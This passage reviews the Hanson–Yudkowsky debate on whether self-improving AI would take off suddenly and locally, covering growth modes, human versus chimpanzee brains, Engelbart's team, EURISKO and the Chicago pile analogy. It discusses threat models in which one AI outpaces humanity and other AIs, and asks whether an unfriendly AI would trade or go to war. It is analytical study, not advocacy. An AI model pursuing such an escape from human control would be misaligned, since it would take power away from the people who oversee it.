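### Slope, resources and efficiency

On 21 November, in "Life's Story Continues", Yudkowsky expanded on the three factors he had named in his comment under "AI Go Foom". Together, they determine the speed of a search, or its "optimization velocity". Slope is how good the nearby designs are and how easy they are to reach. Resources are whatever carries out the search, such as the individuals in a population or the computing power available to a program. Efficiency is how much searching a given amount of resources can do, which depends on how the optimizer works.

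An ordinary adaptation can affect the meta level by increasing resources. If a mutation lets animals get more food from the same land, the population grows and tries out more mutations. Yudkowsky guessed, "not actually doing the math", that natural selection would speed up with the logarithm of the population until it was thoroughly exploring the nearby possibilities. On that guess, a rise from a million animals to a hundred million makes selection only a third faster, because the base-10 logarithm goes from 6 to 8. He thought biologists could test this in a laboratory. With a constant population and slope, total improvement would grow linearly until the genome held as much information as selection can protect from harmful mutations.

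Progress can also accelerate with no change at the meta level. If every new gene creates more opportunities for useful new genes, growth may be exponential even though natural selection works as before. Yudkowsky's thesis was that recursion would add to this acceleration.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection made few changes to the meta level, despite their power, because it cannot plan ahead. A change that will speed up evolution over a thousand generations can spread only if it also helps its carriers within about two generations. This is why biologists can't explain the origin of sex by saying that sex speeds up evolution. Human societies neglect improvements to their own methods for similar reasons, because the benefits come late, are uncertain and go to everyone. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, there are very few past cases from which to learn how large the effect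 of a meta-level change is.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson had published his own history that June, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He described the past as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, or growth modes, each of which gave way suddenly to a much faster one. Between about 2 million and 10,000 years ago, the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Hanson more tentatively added a period before humans in which the largest animal brains grew.

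| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 550 million years ago | 34 million years | – | 16 |
| Hunting and gathering | about 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | about 150 times | 9 |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | in the last few centuries | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

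If the next transition resembles the last two, growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson concluded that the economy would then double every week to month, but dividing his 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The shorter times seem to come from an older paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which estimated that industry, once fully established, would double output every 6.3 years. Dividing that by the same factors gives a little over one week to about five and a half.

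That paper used 54 estimates of world output, starting two million years ago, and tested several curves against them. A single curve that accelerates all the way and becomes infinite in 2004 missed by an average of 10%. A sum of four exponentials missed by only 1.8%. Hanson preferred a model with three modes, in which the output of an old mode, *x*, and a new one, *y*, combine as

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*).

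When *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. The faster mode takes over more abruptly as *a* increases, and the change is very gradual when *a* is close to 0. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which both helped farming and drew on it. The average error was 1.7%.

Hanson also asked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four exponentials gave 35-fold growth by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model he preferred gave only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

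More recent growth also casts doubt on the rates. The three-mode model implies growth of between 5% and 6% a year in 2020, halfway through the transition, on the way to nearly 12%. World output has grown by roughly 3% or 4% in an ordinary year this century, which doubles it about every 20 years. Starting from that doubling time, the same speed-ups would make output double every one to four months in the next mode, still faster than at any time in history.

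The earliest part of the record is very thin, with only a couple of population estimates, drawn from genetic evidence, for the whole forager period. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post, Hanson pointed out that his theory conflicts with the idea of a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. He cited stone spear points that turned out to be 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought, and signs of settled life in Jordan 20,000 years ago. These findings count against a sudden revolution but provide little evidence about whether growth was exponential, or how fast it was. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, another later post by Hanson, extends the sequence back beyond brains to the growth of genomes, where the evidence is older still.

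Despite these doubts, Hanson forecast a huge acceleration in economic growth. He wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. His forecast only needed machines to do most mental work as well as people do, not to become more intelligent than them. Factories could then produce machine workers faster than families can raise human ones, the cost of labour would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and more people and machines would be working on better computers.

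Hanson objected specifically to a local takeoff, based on how innovation usually happens. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that most improvements are small and come from the many people who build and use a thing, and that even a spectacular improvement in one part usually does little for the whole. Radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of the American economy. Labour was different because about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly on wages. This argument explains why economies usually grow smoothly, but not why they jump between growth modes, and Hanson admitted that nobody knew exactly how or why the Industrial Revolution had happened. In the older paper, he suggested that a faster mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The next jump would then be a product of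 the whole economy, but not everyone would necessarily share in it equally.

### Hanson's test of the optimization account

Hanson read Yudkowsky's June post as a theory of what makes growth speed up, and he tested it the same day in "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism". On his reading, new optimization processes, namely natural selection, human culture and a fully self-improving AI, should cause the largest accelerations. Changes to an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should cause the next largest, and ordinary inventions the smallest.

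For the history of life, Hanson used a list of five major events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5), single cells with a nucleus (1.8), sexually reproducing cells (1.1) and multicellular animals (0.6). Perhaps two of these, presumably cells and sex, changed the process of natural selection, and none was a new process. Because the fossil record is poor, Hanson concluded only that the list did not strongly support the theory. The list could hardly have contained a new process, because natural selection began before its first event and human culture began after its last.

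Hanson found a better test in the recent past. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar factors, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to predict a much greater jump for the first humans. Yudkowsky also seemed to attribute farming to writing and industry to scientific thinking. Hanson thought both explanations were wrong. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little help with crops. He found it more plausible that people had slowly learnt enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. Scientific thinking had arisen in many times and places without having much effect by itself. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He had some weak evidence for this from his work on growth modes. Since about 1750 the number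 of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years, although world output was then taking about a century to double.

Hanson argued that if meta-level changes were this loosely linked to growth, the same might be true of AI. A machine might be fully able to change its own workings without knowing which changes would help.

Yudkowsky protested in the comments that Hanson was overinterpreting him. Farming hadn't even occurred to him as a major innovation. When he tried to fit it in, he described planting seeds as an ordinary trick that put more resources into the search by producing a hundred times as many people, most of them badly fed. Surplus crops came later, then tax collectors, governments, cities and specialists, and finally people in the cities invented writing, so he too put writing after farming. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future meta-level change would cause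 an acceleration if past accelerations had no connection with such changes.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in November, in "Observing Optimization", where he argued that population and output don't measure search. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, it will displace the old kind, but there are no more rabbits than before, so the same land will support fewer wolves. Deadlier weapons can reduce a human population too. He recalled that Warren Buffett or his partner Charles Munger had complained of industries in which every new technology costs the firms money and benefits only the customers.

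Biologists had run into the same trouble. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams attacked the common measures of evolutionary progress. He pointed out that the supposedly simple liver fluke goes through more life stages than a frog does. It swims, burrows into a snail, settles on a blade of grass and grows up inside a sheep. He also noted that fishery biologists dreaded archaic fish such as the lamprey and the bowfin because they competed so well.

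Yudkowsky proposed instead to measure how long a new adaptation took to replace an old one after conditions changed, and how much genetic information a species could maintain. He expected sex to have increased both the speed of adaptation and the amount of information. He wouldn't predict whether sex led to more species or fewer, since it speeds up adaptation but also holds populations together by mixing their genes. Biologists could test his two predictions on living populations, but confirming them would support a theory of natural selection, and applying it to AI would require further assumptions.

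Hanson wrote that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he had better have some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky thought that how closely the concepts had to fit the data depended on how hard a question they were used to answer. Predicting the doubling time of the next growth mode takes a close fit, but a much looser one is enough for easy questions, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils in rocks older than complex animals. He thought it was also easy to answer whether growth under recursion would fall in the narrow range that people would experience as gradual, though Hanson plainly did not.

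The same day, Yudkowsky analyzed Hanson's list of fossil events in terms of slope, resources and efficiency. He said cells had mostly made the slope steeper, by letting a group of chemicals keep the benefits of its own work. Multicellular animals opened up a huge new region of designs without changing how selection operated. DNA was hard to place because it opened up new designs and stored information more accurately, and he admitted that "our abstractions are already breaking down". He dismissed thread-like bacteria and single cells that have a nucleus with "Meh, so what". He now said that ordinary innovations could be small, medium or huge, and that he had never believed in anything as simple as meta-level determinism.

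Hanson accepted this, agreeing that meta innovations "may well be on average bigger" and that other things matter too, such as how many new designs an innovation brings within reach. The exchange narrowed their disagreement but left Yudkowsky's theory with less support from history. The slope, the resources and the efficiency can all vary, and nobody had measured any of them, so almost any sequence of growth rates would have fit the theory.

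### The quarrel over abstractions

In "The Weak Inside View" Yudkowsky defended settling for such a modest conclusion by arguing that different problems call for different methods. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they understand every part precisely. Someone planning a job much like many earlier ones should ask how long those took, since people who imagine a job step by step are usually too optimistic. But when the causes themselves change, there may be no suitable earlier cases, and then one can only picture the causes and draw loose conclusions, as he had about faster engineers.

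Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence of exponentials stopped. Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, so a break would be "only one or two bits of surprise". He used the growth modes as a rough guide, and had written in a magazine article that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns.

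In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" Hanson used a hammer to show that the features worth comparing depend on the purpose. A hammer's length, head mass and recoil matter for working out how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter for deciding whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing a hammer with a mask is therefore sensible for the second purpose but useless for the first. Hanson compared humans, farming and industry using the concepts of growth economics, and he thought they were similar in the ways that mattered for machine minds.

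In his reply, "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky asked how Hanson had chosen the relevant features. Hanson had written that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but is very awkward to pack. Anyone who pictures packing it will see that shape matters too, so choosing an abstraction already requires some idea of the causes. Yudkowsky wrote that to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

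Hanson defended his abstractions by saying they came from economics, not from an arbitrary list of past events. Yudkowsky was predicting that stronger feedback would cause a sudden acceleration in a mostly autonomous system whose capacity depended on its knowledge, and growth economists already had concepts for such systems. This is a good answer to the charge that nothing in the past resembles a self-improving AI. It is a weaker answer on locality, because the mostly autonomous systems that growth economists study are usually whole economies, and Yudkowsky's claim was about one machine inside an economy.

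The argument returned on 4 December, after Hanson had urged people to test new theories on familiar subjects before applying them to distant ones. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky replied that a theory can pass such a test without the test supporting its details. He took an example from the economics of endogenous growth, which explains rising productivity from within the economy. In one influential model, new ideas are combinations of old ones. If people combine them three at a time, *N* ideas allow

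*N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!)

combinations, which is 120 for ten ideas and 161,700 for a hundred. There are soon far more than anyone can explore, so growth depends on the number of explorers. But any theory with more ideas than people to exploit them predicts this equally well, and the data do not show that inventors really combine ideas in threes. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to build an AI on this principle would quickly discover how little it explained.

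In Hanson's own paper on growth modes, a sum of four exponentials fits the past almost as well as the three-mode model, and the four exponentials did better when Hanson tested both on data up to 1900. Yet the three-mode model puts the next doubling time at between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, while the four exponentials allow anything from under three weeks to four years. The historical data don't settle which model is right, so the forecast depends heavily on a choice Hanson made.

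When Yudkowsky asked which tested concepts could predict the effect of researchers who run on computers, Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper on growth with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky read it and found that the machines made labour cheaper but never thought faster than people. He asked for a rule, applying to both of them, on how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it stopped being standard. Hanson gave none. He said the simplest economic models use a single quantity for labour, which covers the number of workers and their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky objected that having a hundred times as many researchers achieves much less than giving the original researchers a hundred times as long. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research.

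Hanson was applying established tools, but extending them to AI was also partly his own work. His predictions were still more testable than Yudkowsky's. He gave doubling times, checked his models against a century of data he had not used to fit them, and published a figure for industry that now looks much too fast. Yudkowsky predicted a direction and, for AI, a threshold, but did not say where the threshold was.

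Hanson had also noticed in June that Yudkowsky's theory had no stated implications for what he called "transition inequality", or how unevenly a new mode's gains would fall. Of Yudkowsky's posts on natural selection and farming, only the one about the first replicator deals with this directly. The folded graph does not show how unevenly the gains would fall either. If many firms own AIs that improve one another's designs, what the economy produces changes the part of it that does the optimizing. Such an economy also has no protected meta level, and it could grow explosively without any one machine getting ahead.

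## Why human brains outran chimpanzee brains

Humans and chimpanzees shared ancestors until a few million years ago, but only humans went on to write, build engines and program computers. Yudkowsky drew two arguments from this. First, natural selection seemed to have acted on the human line with roughly constant pressure, without needing vastly more time for each further improvement to the brain, so he thought an AI improving its own design need not run into steeply diminishing returns. Second, a small genetic difference had enabled humans to make nearly all the later progress, so a modest change in an AI's design might also have a huge effect.

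### Believer and Skeptic

In *Surprised by Brains*, posted on 23 November 2008, Yudkowsky imagined two observers arguing about some primates that have just begun to talk. The observers know the history of the universe but have never noticed an intelligence, including their own. Believer thinks that brains working together will design things about a thousand times faster than natural selection does. Skeptic had supposed an advantage of perhaps 50%, in which case brains would need another eight billion years to catch up, and the Sun will have expanded by then.

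Skeptic sensibly objects that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a hand axe is crude compared with a dividing cell. Brains also have no ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, so Skeptic doesn't see how they could make anything complicated. Believer can only answer that brains will think of a way. When asked how a brain could find good designs without running millions of trials, Believer says "abstraction", which sounds to Skeptic like clairvoyance: a brain looks at how well a few designs work, infers something about designs it hasn't tried, and skips to a much better one.

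The joke is that Believer is also far too cautious. Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains will need only ten years to design a machine with a thousand parts.

Skeptic then asks why chimpanzees should be left out. They share 95% of their genome with the talking primates, so Skeptic argues that they ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if they are worse at everything, the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that both species gain from trade. Suppose that in an hour a hominid can make six spears or gather six kilos of fruit, and a chimpanzee can make one spear or gather three kilos. If a spear trades for two kilos, the hominid can turn an hour of spear-making into twelve kilos of fruit. The chimpanzee can get six spears for four hours of gathering, instead of spending six hours making them.

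The law assumes that trade is worth the effort it takes. Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's help is worth. The reply is fair, but it depends on a large gap in ability, which Believer has trouble explaining. Perhaps childhood learning compounds, slightly better abstraction allows much faster search, or a brain becomes able to control itself. Perhaps thinking has a threshold, so that adding one missing component greatly increases ability. Or hominids may have reached a point where further gains come quickly, and chimpanzees haven't reached it yet. Believer doesn't know which of these explanations is right, or whether all of them are.

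The 95% genetic overlap that Skeptic cites doesn't indicate how far human and chimpanzee abilities differ, because shared genes can be active at different times and to different degrees, and a small change in a brain can have large effects on what the animal does. But the dialogue doesn't show that small changes are likely to have large effects in an AI. Yudkowsky wrote it knowing how human history turned out, and could have written a similar one about a failed invention in which Skeptic was right. When a commenter asked how this was not a surface analogy, he replied that it was, and that if it proved anything the debate would have ended. He later explained that the dialogue's main purpose was to counter "absurdity bias" by showing how surprising intelligence would have seemed beforehand.

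Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty on 3 December, in reply to Hanson's advice to test theories on familiar subjects first. He asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that an observer could have tested before it arrived. Hanson said it was hard to know what evidence such an observer would have had, and accepted that some observers might not have had enough to "do a decent job".

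### Cascades

The next day's post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, explained the gap more fully. A cascade is a series of improvements in which each one makes the next easier to reach. Yudkowsky guessed that our ancestors' ability to model other minds led to better models of their own minds, then to language, then to politics. Politics rewarded individuals who could outwit their rivals, and wit became attractive to mates. He did not insist on this order because he said it was hard to determine from fossils. He argued that no single improvement put humans ahead, and that the cascade never started in chimpanzees.

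Yudkowsky argued that natural selection worked on human brains at its usual rate, but in a range of possible designs where one useful change lay close to the next. "Walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs", he wrote.

If general intelligence needs one last part, a missing gear, then a project that finds it could leap ahead of others that have all the rest. A cascade of many separate improvements gives competitors more chances to find some of them, unless one machine goes through the whole series very quickly. In "Hard Takeoff", on 2 December, Yudkowsky considered both possibilities. He noted that an evolved brain can't literally have been one gear short of working, since it had to work at every stage. He thought the human change might even have been partly in motivation, with more curious individuals making better use of the brains they had. The gap between humans and chimpanzees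 gave "only a light suggestion" of a threshold, in his view, because the two lines had split long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation.

### Constant selection and diminishing returns

Yudkowsky's argument about the difficulty of making brains is separate from his explanation of the human lead. It answers the objection from diminishing returns, and a simple equation shows why that objection matters. Let *I* be intelligence, *P* the optimization pressure on it, and *g*(*I*) the improvement that one unit of pressure buys at that level. Then

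d*I*/d*t* = *P* · *g*(*I*).

If the objectors are right, *g* falls steeply, for example as *e*⁻ᴵ. Under constant pressure, each further unit of intelligence then takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. If the pressure instead rises in proportion to intelligence, as it might in an AI that improves itself, this hardly helps, and progress still slows. But if *g* is constant, the same feedback produces exponential growth, as it did with the wheelbarrow. Whether feedback leads to a takeoff therefore depends on the shape of *g*, and Yudkowsky thought the human lineage offered evidence about that shape.

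In "Recursive Self-Improvement", on 1 December, he gave three observations:

- The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.
- Human intelligence doesn't need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power. Yudkowsky put the human brain at three times the size expected of a primate with a human's body, and the prefrontal cortex at six times.
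- Building a human brain does not seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky concluded that returns had not diminished on the way to the human level, and had probably increased slightly. Human brains then produced knowledge and technology at an exponential rate or faster. He therefore expected recursive self-improvement to end in either a flat line or a foom, because a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

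The argument depends on the selection pressure on brains having been constant, and Yudkowsky himself had doubts about this. He suggested that selection on brain proteins may have become stronger over the last few million years, either through sexual selection or because differences in brains came to explain more of the variation in reproductive success. In his 2011 in-person debate with Hanson, he explained that total selection is limited. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive to reproduce, selection can supply at most three bits per generation, since sixteen halved three times is two. But this limit applies to all traits together, so if the brain's share of selection rose from 1% to 10%, the pressure on brains would rise tenfold with no change in the total. A steady rate of improvement would then be consistent with sharply diminishing returns.

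The result also depends on the measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky estimated that hominid brains had grown fivefold in about five million years. If they grew at a constant percentage rate, they added more than three times as much volume in the last million years as in the first. Such growth is accelerating when measured by volume but steady when measured in doublings. Neither measures intelligence, and nobody has a measure of intelligence that applies across extinct species.

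The named species also don't mark equal steps. *Homo habilis* is now commonly dated to about 2.4 million years ago, *Homo erectus* to about 2 million and *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000. The step from *erectus* to *sapiens* therefore took roughly four times as long as the step from *habilis* to *erectus*. That is less than Yudkowsky's factor of ten, but it hardly suggests acceleration, and there are too few fossils to conclude much either way.

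Brain size may have depended on food as well as on good designs. *Neurons all the way down* (2018), a blog post about neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work, reports that a primate's neuron count is roughly proportional to its body mass, and that apes are the main exception. Their diets don't supply enough calories for brains as large as the trend predicts. So apes may have unusually small brains for their size, rather than humans having unusually large ones. Herculano-Houzel credits cooking with giving humans the extra energy. If she is right, the growth of the brain partly reflects when our ancestors had enough energy to support more neurons, and is weaker evidence of how hard it was to find a better design.

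The evidence for high returns also comes from a single lineage. The ancestors of today's chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans had just as much time, but selection did not give them anything like human abilities. Yudkowsky's account of cascades allows for this, since it treats the human line as the one that happened to reach a point where one improvement led to others. If so, low returns may be the usual case. The human example is also a biased sample, because only a species that had got this far could ask the question. Yudkowsky discussed this bias in his 2013 paper on returns.

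The human record is evidence against one strong form of the objection, that from the start each small improvement to a brain must be far harder to make than the last. It is not direct evidence about improvements beyond the human level, or about engineers, who search differently from natural selection. Yudkowsky admitted a "small conceivable loophole" here, that intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where evolution had met increasing ones. He thought this unlikely, partly because its proponents never explained why returns should diminish near the human level and not far above it.

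### The barrier between species

Hanson did not dispute any of this in his reply to the dialogue. He had written in June that he did not know enough about the first humans to comment on what caused their growth. He argued that the gains stayed with one species because genes can hardly cross between species. Once early humans had stumbled on important changes to the brain, chimpanzees could not acquire them, and the changes could spread only as humans did. Human inventions, however, can be copied by other people. Languages, cultures and incompatible standards slow the copying, but enough of it happens to limit the advantage of whoever comes first.

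Hanson developed his comparison of the arrivals of humans, farming and industry when he and Yudkowsky met in 2011. He argued that the first humans displaced their rivals because the two groups had few ways to share technology or help each other. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking new land and through locals copying and interbreeding with them. By the time industry arrived, the leading regions needed to trade with the rest of the world. In his view, the first movers' advantage has shrunk as innovations have become easier to share, and a local AI takeoff would reverse this trend.

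Neanderthals were closer competitors to early humans than chimpanzees were. Their brains were about as large as ours, and most people outside Africa carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA, so some genes passed between the two groups. Neanderthals still disappeared as a separate population about 40,000 years ago. Biologists disagree about how much brain design contributed, as opposed to population size, climate or chance, but the case shows that some sharing doesn't guarantee that both sides survive.

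Yudkowsky was "shocked" by how much Hanson expected ordinary economic concepts to cover. He answered that an AI would progress mainly by rewriting its equivalent of a brain, whereas a human could not simply install an improved cortical algorithm or faster neurons. By the time technology made that possible, the AI could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch. He compared this with the barrier between humans and chimpanzees, which genetic engineers could now cross only because humans had already gained an enormous lead.

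This is a good reason to think that humans would fall behind AIs. It doesn't show that other AIs would fall behind the first one, since software that a brain can't run may run perfectly well on another computer. Hanson said at once that this was the point he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue. In a society with several AIs, and perhaps emulations, why would one AI's discoveries not soon spread to the rest? Yudkowsky had called trade between AIs unlikely, but in this exchange he gave no reason for it. His later answer was that AIs would differ too much in design for one to make easy use of another's improvements.

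Hanson also asked why an unfriendly AI would not use its discoveries to trade instead of going to war. Only this question concerns what an AI would want. The rest of the exchange is about how selection improves brains, what those brains can do, and whether others can copy them, and no step of the argument refers to a utility function. Hanson again objected mainly to the idea that a takeoff would be local, rather than to its speed.

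### Brain design and culture

A central question in the 2011 debate was how much of the human lead came from better individual brains and how much from culture. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, the overall design of a mind. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans and know some things that humans don't, such as how to draw ants from a nest with a stick, yet they don't do better in any branch of science. Hanson emphasized content, the many separate skills and facts a mind contains. He thought the obvious explanation for faster human growth was that language let people pass on what they had learnt. He said an isolated group with somewhat better brains would still lose to modern society because it would lack everything that society had accumulated.

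Hanson even doubted that weak reasoning was the main thing keeping chimpanzees out of the economy. He said they could do many useful jobs if they were willing to take instructions, and that people employ animals for their docility rather than their cleverness. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Kanzi, a bonobo (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) who picked up human symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his mother. Growing up among humans gave Kanzi remarkable abilities but did not make him a scientist, so access to human culture is evidently not enough without a brain that can absorb it.

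Experiments since then have narrowed the apparent gap in individual reasoning. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two boxes that might contain food. A rattle in the first box suggested an apple. When the experimenter then pulled out a stone, the chimpanzees switched to the second box, although the evidence for it had looked weaker at first. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, said none of the team had expected them to manage it. At least in simple cases, then, the ability to revise beliefs doesn't separate humans from other apes.

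More direct evidence for the role of culture comes from a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about three-quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third. The children had the advantage of being tested by humans, but the results fit the view, now common among anthropologists and defended at length by Joseph Henrich, that humans succeed mainly by learning from one another over many generations.

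Brain design still matters on this view, because social learning needs a brain suited to it. When a population has more to learn, selection favours better learners, so genes and culture can each speed up the evolution of the other. Yudkowsky can still argue that a fairly small change in design made cumulative culture possible, but the gains then came slowly, from many people sharing discoveries. *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before farming. A single AI would need to do the work of that whole population or draw on what people have already written down, as Yudkowsky expected it to do through the internet.

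Hanson granted in 2011 that "something happened" between chimpanzees and humans, and asked how many more changes of that kind remained. He thought a machine in a basement would need many of them to overtake the world, while Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. The human case can't settle this because it is a single example of such a change, and we can't tell from it how many others remain.

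## Engelbart's team and EURISKO, two feedback loops that died out

Besides the single success of human evolution, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over two self-improving systems that had stopped improving: Engelbart's research team, which built computer tools in California in the 1960s, and EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules in the early 1980s. Hanson used the team as evidence against a local AI takeoff. Yudkowsky had to explain why both feedback loops had died out when he thought an AI's might not.

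### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson based UberTool, his imaginary company, on the way tools help to improve other tools. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. For example, a better lathe cuts better gears, and better gears make a better lathe. When such cycles are short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought most storms soon die out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

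Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing UberTool's business plan. The company has picked a promising set of tools and will spend millions on using them to improve one another rapidly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own tool developers until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of this would justify an investment, so he asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had that chance.

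UberTool's plan has the same structure as the argument for a local takeoff, but without an AI. It includes the feedback, the secrecy and the growing lead, but the tools have no goals and need not be described as an agent. The loop needs only a ranking of the tools, which the staff provide. If recursion by itself made a takeoff likely, UberTool would be a good investment. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation of the same order as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming set too low a standard. He would also distrust UberTool if it talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not behave that way.

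### Engelbart's team

The next day Hanson named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to carrying out the plan. In "Augmenting Human Intellect", a 1962 report for the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. He defined the title as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015, slides for a discussion group). He wanted a whole way of working rather than a collection of clever tricks. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

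Hanson thought conditions could hardly have been better for a takeoff driven by a team improving its own tools, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Soon after the computer, the most powerful invention of the century, appeared, Engelbart understood how well computer tools could improve one another and foresaw what many of them would look like. He also led a skilled team for years. Yet by Hanson's account, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart kept trying. When he spoke at Stanford in 1998, in a session published as Engelbart and Ruilifson (1999), *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*, the host remarked that the industry still hadn't worked out how to use some of his thirty-year-old ideas.

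Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a few key insights. He thought that traveling through time to see modern tools would probably have helped Engelbart little, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from the many people who build and use them. He asked why the same plan should be more believable if a small team of AI minds, or a single one, replaced the toolmakers.

The loss of funding makes the case harder to interpret, because a team without money stops whether or not its feedback loop could have sustained itself. Huge productivity gains would have given sponsors a reason to keep paying, but researchers seldom capture much of the value they create. Yudkowsky doubted that Einstein had died with even a thousandth of the value he had created. Engelbart's failure also does little to favor either view, since neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky would have expected a 1960s software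 team to take over the world.

Yudkowsky's first explanation for the success of human brains and the failure of Engelbart was "recursivity", along with cumulative advantage. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the word "recursivity", and he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Yudkowsky spent several posts in late November trying to make the idea more precise.

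### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky borrowed the multiplication factor, *k*, from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which escape while others split other uranium atoms. *k* is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that cause another split. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium into a pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

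On 2 December, with the fifty-seventh layer in place, the team began to pull out the last neutron-absorbing rod. Each time they moved it, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It then doubled every two minutes, with *k* at 1.0006.

When *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads on average to *k* others, then to *k*² more, and so on. The total is finite:

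1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

At a *k* of 0.9994 the chain dies out after a total of about 1,667 neutrons, but at 1.0006 the total grows without limit until something stops the reaction. A very small change in the pile can therefore turn the first kind of reaction into the second. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who expected fifty-seven layers to behave much like fifty-six would have endangered every student at the university.

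The speed of growth depends on the length of each round as well as on *k*. At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,160 rounds, so the rounds in Fermi's pile must have averaged about a tenth of a second. If each round had lasted a day, the radiation would have taken more than three years to double. Yudkowsky wrote a week later that human knowledge had built on itself with *k* above 1 while brains stayed roughly the same. That growth took centuries. A *k* above 1 makes a loop self-sustaining, but a foom also needs short rounds or a much larger *k*.

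For AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Neutrons are all alike, but a programmer can't repeatedly make the same improvement to the same line of code, and nobody has a common unit for counting different improvements. He thought one might still ask, very roughly, what an AI's average *k* was.

### A compiler that compiles itself

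An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. If it is written in the language it translates, it can also compile itself. This can make the compiler faster but not better at optimizing, because it must preserve what a program does. The faster compiler applies the same optimizations as before, so another pass produces the same code and the apparent recursion stops. Engineers rely on this when building GCC, a widely used compiler. The standard procedure compiles it three times and checks that the second and third results match.

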